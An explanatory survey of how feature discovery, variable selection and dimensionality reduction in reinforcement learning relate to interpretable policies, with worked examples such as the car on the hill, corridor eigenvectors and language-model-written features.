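# Feature discovery, variable selection and dimensionality reduction in reinforcement learning as steps toward interpretable policies

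## Reinforcement learning, state features and what it means to understand a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, finance and medical treatment. In many of these uses someone has to check the policy before it runs, but a policy that feeds many measurements through a neural network is very hard to check by reading it.

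One response is to change the description of the situation that the policy works from. Variable selection keeps some of the measurements and drops the rest. Feature discovery computes new quantities from them. Dimensionality reduction combines the measurements into a few numbers. Each changes what a person has to follow to understand the policy, and dimensionality reduction can easily make the policy harder to understand.

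### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A state here is a list of d numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_d). Each number is a state variable, such as a position, a speed or a blood measurement. A feature is any quantity computed from the state variables and used as input to the policy.

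The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives after 20 steps is worth about 0.36 at the start. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can follow that policy by picking the action with the highest Q in each state.

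Much of the early work on state variables uses one algorithm for estimating that function. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, named it fitted Q iteration. It needs only a file of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The algorithm starts with an estimate Q₀ that is zero everywhere. In round N it computes a target for every recorded transition,

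r + γ · max over a′ of Q_{N−1}(s′, a′),

and then fits a regression model that predicts the target from s and a. The fitted model is Q_N. Round 1 therefore predicts the immediate reward, round 2 looks two steps ahead, and so on. Any regression method will do for the fitting, so whatever makes a regression easier (fewer inputs, or better ones) is likely to make the reinforcement learning easier as well.

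### A car on a hill

For example, in the "car on the hill" problem, as Ernst and colleagues define it, a car sits in a valley and has to get over the summit on its right. The state has two variables, the position p, between −1 and 1, and the speed v, between −3 and 3. Every tenth of a second, the agent chooses between full acceleration (+4) and full deceleration (−4). The reward is 1 when the car passes p = 1 within the speed limit, −1 when it runs off the left end or goes too fast, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.95.

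The lowest point of the valley is at p = −0.5, and the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up from there. With the published mass, gravity and hill shape, climbing from the bottom to p = 0 takes about 2.45 units of energy, but the engine supplies only 2 over that distance. So a car at rest at the bottom has to reverse up the left-hand slope first to gain speed on the way down.

It follows that neither variable is enough by itself. Two cars at the same position can need different actions. At p = −0.5, a car at rest should reverse, but a car moving right at 2.5 should accelerate, since its speed and the engine's push together are enough to carry it over. Two cars with the same speed can also need different actions. A car at rest should reverse at p = −0.5 but accelerate at p = −0.9, high on the left slope.

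Ernst and colleagues ran fitted Q iteration on 1,000 episodes of random driving, with 58,090 transitions, of which only 18 reached the summit. With an ensemble of 50 regression trees for each action, the learned policy scored about 0.30 on average over a grid of starting states, compared with 0.36 for the best possible policy. They then added irrelevant variables to the state, each a random number between −2 and 2. Even ten such variables hardly changed the score of the best tree ensembles. Nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the most similar recorded states, got worse fastest.

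This robustness helps the learner but is of little use to someone trying to understand the policy. The policy still takes twelve inputs and compares the outputs of dozens of trees. A reader who didn't already know that ten of the inputs were noise would have to examine the trees to find out.

### Selecting, discovering, reducing

Adding just one of those random variables, n, to the car's state gives, for example, s = (p, v, n) = (−0.5, 2.5, 1.3). All three operations can be applied to this state, and they produce quite different results.

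Variable selection picks a set G of positions in the list and passes the subvector s_G to the policy. With G = {1, 2}, the policy receives (−0.5, 2.5). Both numbers keep their names and units because selection computes nothing new. Leaving out n loses no useful information here, since n has no influence on the car. With G = {1}, the policy would receive −0.5 for both the resting car and the moving one, so it could not respond differently to them.

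Feature discovery constructs functions f₁(s), …, f_k(s), usually by some automatic search, and passes on their values. k can be smaller or larger than d. For the car, a search might find the total energy, kinetic plus potential. At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero, so the energy is ½ · 2.5² − 9.81 · 0.25, or about 0.67. This number bears directly on whether the car can get over the summit, which a person would otherwise have to work out from position and speed. It does not record which way the car is moving, so a policy built on it would probably need the speed as well.

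Dimensionality reduction maps the whole state to k numbers, with k smaller than d. The map may be linear, with a matrix W of k rows and output Ws, or it may be an encoder, a neural network trained to output k numbers. Let W be the single row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The policy then receives −0.30 + 0.75 + 0.13 = 0.58, which has no unit. A car standing still near the summit, at p = 0.9 with n = 0.4, also gives 0.58. The policy might correctly accelerate in both cases, but a person who sees only 0.58 cannot tell where the car is.

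These operations overlap. A matrix whose rows each contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros selects variables, and any encoder is a set of functions of the state. The operations differ in how freely they can transform the state, since selection can only copy variables while an encoder can combine all of them.

### What a reader needs from a policy

The word "interpretable" often covers three requirements that are useful to separate. The policy should have few inputs, since nobody can hold fifty quantities in mind. Each input should have a meaning. Finally, a person should be able to read and carry out the rule that leads from the inputs to the action.

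The literature on interpretability supports the separation. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) adopts two older notions from machine learning. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it by hand, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so a very deep decision tree is not simulatable, while a neural network with a few hidden nodes may be. Decomposability depends on the inputs, so even a short rule is not decomposable if it uses complicated engineered features.

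A policy that uses few inputs can still be hard to understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats sparsity as only one component of interpretability. It gives the example of an image classifier, which would not become easier to understand by using only a few pixels. Sparsity helps with tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of past strokes, already means something. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that policies for video games should take objects in the image as inputs rather than pixels. It also points out that decision trees that imitate neural policies often have too many nodes for people to follow, which is a problem with the rule rather than the inputs.

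Variable selection can reduce the number of inputs to a policy while preserving whatever meaning the original variables had. It cannot give meaning to variables that had none, such as pixels. It also leaves the form of the rule unchanged, but when only two variables remain, the whole policy can be shown as a picture. Ernst and colleagues did this for the car, marking each point of the position–speed plane with the action the policy selects there. The trees that produce the picture remain unreadable, but for a task this small the picture may be all a reader wants.

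Feature discovery can supply meaningful inputs where the raw variables lack meaning. It can also shorten the rule, because a good feature computes part of what the rule would otherwise have to compute. The shorter rule helps the reader only if the feature is itself easy to understand. A physicist recognises the energy of the car at once, but a formula with thirty terms only moves the difficulty from the rule into the input. Feature discovery also does not necessarily reduce the number of inputs, since it often adds features to the state variables instead of replacing them.

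Dimensionality reduction reliably leaves a policy with few inputs, but those inputs usually no longer have a clear meaning. Reducing the state to two numbers also makes it possible to plot, but nobody can say what the axes represent.

Getting a readable rule requires restricting the form of the policy itself, for example to a short formula or a small tree. Feature discovery, variable selection or dimensionality reduction alone does not produce such a rule.

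### The 2012 claim and the work behind it

The idea that these techniques lead towards understandable policies goes back to a single sentence in *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas* (2012), in which Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues searched for policies short enough to write as formulas. In their review of related work, they wrote that interpretability had received surprisingly little attention in reinforcement learning, and that work on feature discovery, variable selection and dimensionality reduction could count as "first steps towards interpretable solutions". They gave no argument for this, and the works they cited are a mixed group.

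For feature discovery, they cited a 2008 paper by Girgin and Preux, who used genetic programming, a search method that combines and mutates formulas. For dimensionality reduction, they cited a 2003 neuroscience review by Bar-Gad, Morris and Bergman. It deals with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and has little to do with the problem of a person trying to read a policy.

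The three citations for variable selection come closer to a concern with readers. Gunter, Zhu and Murphy wrote in 2007 about selecting variables for optimal decision making. A later article on the same theme, *Variable selection for qualitative interactions* (2009), explains the motive. Standard selection methods look for variables that predict an outcome, so they tend to miss variables that predict little but matter a great deal for choosing a treatment. Fonteneau, Wehenkel and Ernst (2008) come closest in *Variable selection for dynamic treatment regimes*. They observe that clinical trials monitor a large set of indicators, but clinicians often find it more convenient to have treatment rules that use only a few. Castelletti, Galelli and colleagues (2011), in *Tree-based Variable Selection for Dimensionality Reduction of Large-scale Control Systems*, wanted mainly to make good control policies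 easier to learn in systems with many variables of unknown relevance. They also report that the selection can reveal interesting properties of the system.

Putting learning ahead of insight in this way is typical. In *Automatic Feature Selection for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, for example, Kroon and Whiteson have the agent learn a model of how the variables depend on one another, deduce a minimal set of features from it, and compute a policy efficiently on that set. Readability was mostly a by-product of such work and was not tested separately. Showing that an agent learns faster with six variables than with sixty does not establish that people understand the six-variable policy better, which has to be tested in studies with people.

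Maes and colleagues describe an antagonism between performance and interpretability that they call well known in machine learning. Rudin and colleagues reject this as a general law, saying they find no scientific evidence for it. But they concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy, especially in very small models. This concession matters for variable selection because dropping variables is a form of sparsity. In the car example, a policy performs just as well without n but much worse without v.

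### How surveys classify the field now

More than a decade later, researchers still don't agree on how to organize the field. Kohler and colleagues regard the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm as its biggest challenge. Glanois and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which is a property of the model itself, from explainability, which relies on an outside method, usually applied after training, to explain the model's decisions. They divide interpretable reinforcement learning into interpretable inputs, interpretable models of transitions and rewards, and interpretable decision-making. Feature selection, feature discovery and dimensionality reduction fit best under inputs, which they call a first step because people must understand the inputs to understand the decisions later. They add that interpretable inputs typically have fewer dimensions and can speed up learning, so the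 older goal of faster learning is often compatible with the newer goal of interpretability.

Other surveys classify methods by what they explain. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, have one class for the features behind a single action, one for the influence of training and of the decision process, and one for long-term behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews over 250 papers and classifies them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and by how they do so. The two schemes differ on policies written as small decision trees, which Milani and colleagues count as explanations of single actions and Saulières counts as explanations of the whole policy.

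Researchers use the label "interpretable" inconsistently. Saulières classes the formulas of Maes and colleagues as policies that are understandable by their form, which seems right. The same category includes, under decision trees, a 2005 paper by Ernst and colleagues, presumably the one that named fitted Q iteration. But the best policies in that paper came from large ensembles of trees, and Maes and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote it, list ensembles of regression trees among the structures that make policies black boxes. A person can read a rule from a single small tree but not from a vote among fifty large ones, although both are "tree-based".

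## Building new features from the state variables

Someone who knows mechanics had to suggest energy as a feature for the car on the hill. A program can also search for features, but whether a person would recognise the ones it finds depends on how it searches and how it scores candidate features.

In the cart-pole problem, a standard example, a cart on a track has to keep a hinged pole upright. The state has four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. These already determine what happens next, but Girgin and Preux (2008) show in *Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning using Genetic Programming* that an agent learns a good policy much faster if it also receives the sine and cosine of the angle, which are features most people can name. Gravity turns the pole with a torque proportional to the sine of its angle, and a learner that only weights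 and adds its inputs cannot compute the sine from the angle.

### Evolving a list of formulas

Girgin and Preux wanted a program to find such expressions by itself. They used genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidate programs, scores them, and makes new candidates by altering and combining the better ones. Each candidate, or individual, is a list of formulas, and each formula is one feature. The operator comes first in the notation. One of their test problems is the Acrobot, a pendulum with two links and a motor only at the joint between them. A formula for it might look like this:

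(+ (cos θ₁) (cos (+ θ₁ θ₂)))

Let θ₁ be the angle of the first link from hanging straight down, and θ₂ the angle of the second link relative to the first. If both links have length 1, the formula gives how far the free end hangs below the pivot. (This is an illustration, not a formula that the search returned.)

The user chooses which operations the formulas can use. For the Acrobot and a simulated swimmer, these were the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine and square root. For Tetris, minimum, maximum and absolute difference replaced the last three. Each formula applies these operations to state variables, the numbers 1 and 2, or random constants between 0 and 1. The user can also build in knowledge of the task through the choice of operations, for example by allowing sines only where there are angles. The search determines the number of features, up to a limit.

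Five operators produce new individuals:

- Ordinary crossover swaps a branch of a formula in one individual with a branch from another individual.
- Node mutation replaces one symbol with a compatible one, so cos(θ₁ + θ₂) might become cos(θ₁ − θ₂).
- Tree mutation replaces a whole branch with a new random branch of depth three or less.
- Shrinkage replaces an operator with one of its own arguments, which could turn cos(θ₁ + θ₂) into cos θ₁.
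- Feature-list crossover leaves the formulas intact and recombines the lists.

As an example of the last operator, suppose one parent has the features (a₁, a₂, a₃) and the other has (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄, b₅). The program cuts the first list after its second entry and the second list after its first. One child gets (a₁, a₂, b₂, b₃, b₄, b₅) and the other gets (b₁, a₃). The parents had three and five features and the children have six and two, so this operator lets the search vary the number of features as well as their content.

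An individual's score is the performance of an agent that learns with its features, averaged over about 4 to 10 short learning trials. In these trials the policy or the value function is a weighted sum of the features, whereas in the work of Maes and colleagues the formulas are themselves the policies. Girgin and Preux also penalised long formulas, but observed that the penalty had very little effect because sets of simpler functions tended to score higher anyway. This suggests that selecting for fast learning also keeps formulas short, which makes them easier to read, but Girgin and Preux mention the observation only in passing and give no formula lengths.

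Each population had 100 individuals and evolved for 50 generations, with the best 10% passing unchanged into the next generation. With several trials per individual, each problem required tens of thousands of short learning runs. To reduce the running time, Girgin and Preux compiled the formulas into machine code, which made the largest ones run about 75 times faster, and spread the work over a grid of computers. They ran the evolution once per problem, then trained agents again for longer on the features it had found, averaging the results over 20 training runs.

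The discovered features led to better policies on all three problems. On the Acrobot, which has four state variables, agents using these features reached a higher reward than agents using the original variables. The swimmer, a chain of segments that moves by applying torques at its joints, has eight state variables with three segments and twelve with five. Policies that used the discovered features performed about 50% better on the swimmer on average. Populations of 25 and 50 gave worse results on the three-segment swimmer, and Girgin and Preux thought that longer runs might have improved the features further.

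Results on Tetris also improved considerably, but the agent started with variables that people had designed because the bare grid of full and empty cells is hard to learn from. These variables were the heights of the eight columns, the seven height differences between neighbouring columns, the greatest height, the number of holes and the shape of the current piece. The experiment therefore shows that the search can improve on human features, but not that it could have found "height" or "hole" by itself.

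The 20 trainings are good evidence that the features are useful, but they don't show whether a second evolutionary run would find the same ones. If another run produced a quite different list that worked equally well, a reader would have no reason to interpret either one as the right description of the task.

Girgin and Preux describe the resulting functions as "readable by humans (and not hard to comprehend)", and they suggest that people could refine them by hand or transfer them to similar problems. The conference paper prints none of these functions, so its readers cannot judge how readable they are. A person can calculate a formula made of familiar operators but may still not know what it measures, because the search does not keep track of units. It can add an angle to an angular speed, take the square root of the result, and keep the formula if it helps the learner.

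### Features computed from the way states connect

Genetic programming generates candidate features and tests them. Other methods compute features directly from the dynamics, meaning which states lead to which. The best-known example is Mahadevan and Maggioni's proto-value functions, which are computed from a graph with one node for each state and an edge between two states if the agent can step from one to the other.

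Let W be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of connected states and 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each state's number of neighbours. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. For any function f that assigns a number to each state,

fᵀLf = sum over all edges (i, j) of (f(i) − f(j))².

This sum is small if f changes little between neighbouring states, so the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the smoothest functions on the graph. The method uses them as features because value functions are often smooth in the same sense, since the value of a state depends on the values of the states it leads to.

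Take a corridor of four rooms in a row. Rooms 1 and 4 have one neighbour each, and rooms 2 and 3 have two. The Laplacian is

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Room 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Room 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

and it has four eigenvectors, whose scale and sign are arbitrary:

| Eigenvalue | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
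|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3.41 | 0.38 | −0.92 | 0.92 | −0.38 |

As a check, applying the Laplacian to the second eigenvector gives 0.92 − 0.38 = 0.54 for room 1, which is 0.59 times the original entry, 0.92.

The first eigenvector is a constant. The second falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other, so a person would call it position. The third separates the end rooms from the middle rooms. The fourth changes sign at every step and has no natural name.

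The same pattern tends to hold in larger spaces, where the first few functions vary slowly across the states and the later ones oscillate more rapidly. Even the slowly varying functions can be hard to interpret. In a square room, the smoothest east–west function and the smoothest north–south function have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally good eigenvector, and the program may return a diagonal direction that no person would have chosen. Proto-value functions also have no formula to read, so a person has to interpret each one by plotting its values over the states. This works for a corridor or a maze but not for a swimmer with twelve state variables.

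The calculation does not use rewards, so the features stay the same if the goal moves from room 4 to room 1. An agent can therefore reuse them when its task changes. However, they describe only the building and contain no information about the agent's goal.

### Features computed from the error in the values

The Bellman error basis functions of Parr and colleagues bring the reward back in. They are defined for a fixed policy. Suppose that the agent has an estimate V̂ₖ of the value function, built from k features. The next feature is the amount by which the estimate disagrees with its own one-step prediction:

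φₖ₊₁(s) = E[r + γ V̂ₖ(s′)] − V̂ₖ(s),

where E is the average over what can happen in the next step. The algorithm adds this function to the features, fits the values again, and repeats.

Suppose the agent in the corridor always walks right. It receives a reward of 1 in room 4, where the episode ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true values of the four rooms are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The algorithm starts with no features, so V̂₀ is zero everywhere and the error equals the reward. The first feature is therefore (0, 0, 0, 1), which a person could call "in the goal room". After the fit, V̂₁ is also (0, 0, 0, 1). The only remaining error is in room 3, where the one-step prediction is 0.9 and the estimate is 0. The second feature is therefore (0, 0, 0.9, 0), or "one step from the goal". The third feature picks out room 2 and the fourth picks out room 1. The values are then exact, but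 the algorithm has needed one feature for every state.

These features are this clear because the algorithm started with no features. If it starts with a constant feature, as is common, the usual least-squares method fits a value of about 0.77 to every room, and the first new feature is (−0.08, −0.08, −0.08, 0.23). The next is (−0.075, −0.075, 0.15, 0). Each new feature is what the earlier ones did not account for, so a reader cannot interpret the third without knowing the first two.

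In a large problem nobody can list the error state by state, so a regression model has to learn it from recorded transitions. Girgin and Preux (2008), in *Basis Function Construction in Reinforcement Learning using Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, do this with a neural network that grows one unit at a time. They first fit a Q-function as a weighted sum of the current features, using an algorithm called least-squares policy iteration. For each recorded transition they then compute the residual,

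Q̂(s, a) − (r + γ Q̂(s′, π(s′))),

where π is the current policy. Next they train several candidate units so that each unit's output correlates as strongly as possible with the residual. The unit with the strongest correlation joins the network, its incoming weights never change again, and its output becomes a new feature. Then the fitting starts over.

Every candidate unit receives all the original features and the outputs of all the units already in the network. If g is the unit's activation function, the first discovered feature has the form h₁ = g(w · φ), the second has the form h₂ = g(w′ · φ + u h₁), and the tenth contains the previous nine. This nesting lets the network build complicated functions quickly but makes the features much harder to read than the formulas that the same two researchers evolved in the same year.

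Preux, Girgin and Loth later gave a general argument for building features this way in *Feature Discovery in Approximate Dynamic Programming*. They maintain that finding a good representation of the state and approximating the value function are a single problem. An approximator that adds terms as it needs them is discovering features, since each new term is a nonlinear function of the state variables. In the problems they consider, the state already contains everything an optimal policy needs, and they want policies of identical quality in less computing time.

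One of the approximators they describe gives features that are easier to interpret. Each feature is a bump, usually Gaussian, centred on a recorded state, and it measures how close the current state is to the recorded one. The algorithm keeps only a small number of these features. A person may not be able to put a feature into words, but could look up its recorded state to see what the current state is being compared with.

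### Whether a person can name the feature

All of these methods can help a learner, but the features they produce differ in how easily people can name them. People can always write down an evolved formula, and they can name it if it matches a familiar quantity, such as height or energy. They can name a smooth function on a graph if they can draw the states and see a pattern. For a Bellman error feature, they can usually find only a name such as "where the estimate was still too low after six features", which describes the algorithm's progress and gives little information about the task.

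A feature with a good name may still not help explain what the agent does. In the corridor where the agent always walks right, the value function has four different values, which features such as "one step from the goal" describe perfectly. But the policy can be described without any features, because the agent goes right in every state.

The opposite case, in which the corridor has an exit worth 1 at each end, is worse. The values of the rooms are now 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which is exactly 0.95 plus about 0.07 times the third eigenvector, the one that separates the ends from the middle. A program that chose features by how well they fit the values would keep this eigenvector and give position a weight of zero. But the best move is left in room 2 and right in room 3. Position distinguishes these rooms, while the eigenvector is −0.71 in both, so a policy with only the eigenvector as input could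 not reliably pick the best move in both.

An agent can still act correctly with those values if it knows where each move leads. In room 2 it compares a value of 1 on the left with 0.9 on the right. This comparison of the next states explains the move without using the feature of the current state. Similarly, if most of a Q-function's value Q(s, a) is the same for every action, features that account for nearly all of its size can cancel out when the agent compares actions. *Variable selection for qualitative interactions* raises the same problem for medical treatments.

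The genetic programming experiments partly avoid this problem. On the Acrobot and the swimmer, the features went directly into the policy, and the search scored them by how well that policy performed. A feature set that did not distinguish left from right would have scored badly, though an irrelevant formula could still survive alongside useful ones. In Tetris, the features went into a value function, so they may still explain values without explaining actions.

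### Features that a language model writes as code

Large language models have changed this search by proposing features as short functions, usually with a name and a comment.

*LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents LESR, an early system of this kind built around a version of GPT-4. The prompt describes the task and the meaning of each state variable. The language model then writes a Python function that computes new quantities from the state, and a second function that uses them to give the agent extra rewards. The system adds the new quantities to the original state variables, so the policy has more inputs. In a maze, for example, the original state held the coordinates of the agent and the target, and the new feature was the distance between them.

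LESR tries several pairs of functions in each round, trains an agent briefly with each pair, and reports the results back to the language model. The report includes a number for every state variable and feature, called its Lipschitz constant. For a feature x and reward r, it is the largest value of

|r₁ − r₂| / |x₁ − x₂|

over pairs of recorded moments. A low constant means that the reward changes gradually as the feature changes. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, lower constants improve the convergence of value functions, and they use the number to guide the language model away from unhelpful features. In a task with a four-legged robot, the constant was 560.2 for the original state and 168.1 for the generated features.

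For a reader, this criterion has two weaknesses. As defined, it depends on units, so multiplying a feature by ten divides its constant by ten without adding information. It also favours features that track the reward, which can miss what the action depends on, as in the corridor with two exits.

After a million training steps, LESR scored on average 29% above its base algorithm, TD3, on five simulated movement tasks. On a set of robotics tasks, its success rate was 30 percentage points higher. These figures include the extra rewards; with the features alone, the gains were 24% and 8 points. The effect of the features varied widely across the robotics tasks. They raised the success rate from 0.07 to 0.78 in a task where a robot arm pushes an object, but slightly lowered it in two tasks with a robot hand.

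Results for the swimmer task show how little the usefulness of a feature may have to do with the policy's own inputs:

| What LESR added | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing (TD3 alone) | 84.9 |
| Features as inputs to the policy | 132.0 |
| Extra rewards computed from features, policy sees only the original state | 160.2 |
| Both | 164.2 |

A policy that never received the features performed almost as well as one that did. The features seem to have helped here mainly by improving the reward during training, so they may well not show what the trained policy responds to.

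Wang and colleagues describe their features more fully than Girgin and Preux did. They sort the swimmer features into five groups, with names derived from the language model's comments: sines and cosines of the angles, relative angles between neighbouring links, kinetic energy, distance moved, and total torque. They also repeated the search with four random seeds. The first three groups appeared every time, distance appeared three times, and torque appeared once, which is useful evidence that the features are not an accident of one run.

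It is weaker evidence that people can understand them, because the language model supplied the names and the researchers did the sorting. A name may also misdescribe what the code does. A function called "kinetic energy" that adds up squared speeds but leaves out the masses would look convincing in a list, and a reader would find the mistake only by checking the code.

Later systems ask the language model for more. *LERO* (2025) applies the idea to teams of agents, with a prompt that asks for a description of the global state computed from each agent's observations. *Agent^2* (2025) asks for a function that transforms and normalises the state to stabilise learning. Both prompts present the transformation as a way to improve learning. LIMEN, the system in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), goes furthest by replacing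 the original inputs entirely with the generated features. Its instructions to the language model include the sentence "The goal is to help a neural network learn, not to solve the task."

LIMEN uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write and revise pairs of functions, one for the agent's inputs and one for the reward. Each run tests 30 candidate pairs by training agents with them. This search greatly improved success on two grid-world tasks. Agents with the evolved pairs succeeded 97% and 76% of the time during the search, while 30 pairs that the language model wrote independently, without feedback, averaged 2.1% and 0.8%. The search was less reliable on the harder task, where three of five repeated searches never got above 10%.

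Jaswal and colleagues describe recurring patterns in the features, such as relative positions, normalised distances, directions towards objects and indicators of task progress. A person can understand any of these, but the language model tends to write far more than necessary if nothing limits it, the opposite of what Girgin and Preux saw with random changes to formulas. On the easiest task, where the agent has to pick up one object in a nine-by-nine grid, the model wrote 174 features. The excess may even harm learning. On a task where a robot arm follows a moving target, agents did better with the raw state and an evolved reward (70%) than when both were evolved (45%). Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the inputs is to blame and suggest penalising the number of features.

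Their system already sorts candidates partly by that number, in bins such as 1 to 50 and 51 to 100. Someone who cared about readability could compare the best candidate in the lowest bin with the best overall to see roughly how much worse the shorter description is.

An even larger example comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) combines features written by a language model with decision trees and presents the result as interpretable. One of its chess models computes its features with up to 50,000 lines of generated code, which hardly anyone would read in full, even if each function is clear.

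*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) gives a small example of this approach, with only a handful of features. In a task where an agent must unlock a door, the language model writes yes-or-no features such as "key ahead", "key visible" and "door locked ahead", then writes a policy that uses them. The agent opens the door if the door is directly ahead, picks up the key if it can see one, goes to the door once it holds the key, and otherwise explores. A person can follow both the inputs and the rule. However, the researchers watched each policy run and, if it failed, described the failure to the language model and asked for another attempt.

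The main experiments with LESR and LIMEN measure rewards and success rates. They don't ask people to explain a feature, or to use it to predict what an agent will do. A different kind of test, which does say something about actions, comes from Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. Their agent is itself a language model, playing text-based household and science games. Such agents normally receive the full history of the game at every step. Chittepu and colleagues replace the history with a short state, which a program updates after each step:

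sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ is the last action. As in the 2008 work, a genetic algorithm searches for φ by mutation and crossover, but a language model now makes the changes. The search accepts a program only if the agent keeps at least 90% of its original success rate and needs less text than with a naive starting program.

In one household task, where the agent has to find an object and put it somewhere, the resulting state holds the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target's location, what it is carrying and the phase of the task. The agent's input shrank by 71%, and its success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.96. Averaged over all ten kinds of task and three evaluations, its success rate did not differ detectably from that of the agent with the full history. The search failed to find a compact description for two tasks, one with two objects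 and one about forces, where the programs kept something close to a list of recent events.

Chittepu and colleagues call these programs directly inspectable. In their tests, hiding seven of the eight groups of fields significantly lowered the agent's success, by up to 36.1 percentage points. This shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the information in those fields, which is better evidence than the fields' names. A reader still couldn't work out the next action from the fields, because the rule for turning them into an action is inside a large language model.

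## Which state variables a policy needs

Chittepu and colleagues hid groups of fields and found out which ones one agent relied on. The task may not require those fields, because a badly trained agent may rely on a variable that a better one would ignore. Identifying the variables that are enough for any good policy requires a definition that refers only to the decision problem.

### Sufficient states

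Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, give such a definition. The variables s_G that a selection G keeps form a sufficient state if two conditions hold at every step:

- E(r | s, a) = E(r | s_G, a). Once the action is known, the kept variables predict the average reward as well as the whole state does.
- s′_G is independent of the dropped variables, given s_G and a. The dropped variables add no information about the next values of the kept ones.

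The kept variables do not have to predict the next values of the dropped ones. The whole state is always sufficient, and a sufficient state is minimal if it has as few variables as possible.

Ma and colleagues prove that if s_G is sufficient, some optimal policy uses only s_G, and the kept variables, actions and rewards themselves form a Markov decision process. Fitted Q iteration or any other standard algorithm can therefore run on them without the other variables. They also prove that a minimal sufficient state always exists, and that it is unique if the transition function is strictly positive, meaning any state can follow any other under any action.

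Uniqueness matters when the selected variables are read as a list of what the task depends on. Suppose a state records the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. A policy needs only one of the two, so there are two minimal sufficient states, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The uniqueness condition fails here because each Celsius value allows only one Fahrenheit value, which makes most combinations of values impossible.

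The definition covers only the average reward, so a sufficient state can omit a variable that increases the reward's variance without changing its mean. Someone worried about rare bad outcomes would want to see that variable.

### Progress, wind and water temperature

Consider a toy sailing problem with three state variables. The progress that the boat made in the last minute is x₁, the wind is x₂ (positive from the left and negative from the right), and the water temperature is x₃. The agent sets the sail to a = +1 or a = −1. The reward is r = x₁, and the variables change as follows:

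- x₁′ = a·x₂ + noise
- x₂′ = a new draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1
- x₃′ = 0.9·x₃ + noise

One way to select variables is to keep those that predict the reward. This keeps x₁ but misses x₂, because the wind affects the reward only a minute later. Past progress contains no information about the present wind, so a policy that sees only x₁ makes zero progress on average, whatever its rule. A policy that matches the sail to the sign of x₂ progresses by about 0.80 per minute.

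Another way is to keep every variable that predicts either the reward or the next state. This keeps x₂ because it predicts the next x₁, but it also keeps x₃ because x₃ predicts its own next value. The selection is sufficient but not minimal, and a person reading the policy would have to work out why the water temperature is included.

Working backwards from the reward gives the right answer. The variable x₁ predicts the reward, x₂ predicts the next x₁, and nothing predicts the next x₂, so the search stops at {x₁, x₂}. Ma and colleagues built their algorithm, SEEK, on this idea. They also simulated a similar problem with twenty variables, two of which formed the minimal sufficient state. Selection by reward alone most often found one of the two, while selection by reward and next state kept eleven.

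Even the minimal sufficient state contains more than the finished policy needs. The optimal Q-function of the sailing problem is

Q(s, a) = x₁ + γ·a·x₂ + c,

where c is a constant. Past progress adds the same amount to both actions, so it cancels out. The best policy is simply to match the sail to the wind, and it never uses x₁.

### Five levels of state abstraction

A state abstraction is a mapping that treats several states as one. Dropping a variable is a special case that merges all states differing only in that variable. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted abstractions into five levels by what the merged states have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the levels and describes what happens at each to Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its estimate of the Q-function after every step the agent takes.

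| What the merged states share | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| The model: expected rewards and the chances of moving to each merged group | Yes |
| The Q-values of every policy | Yes |
| The optimal Q-value of every action | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes, but the estimates may never settle unless the agent's behaviour during learning is fixed |
| The best action only | Not always |

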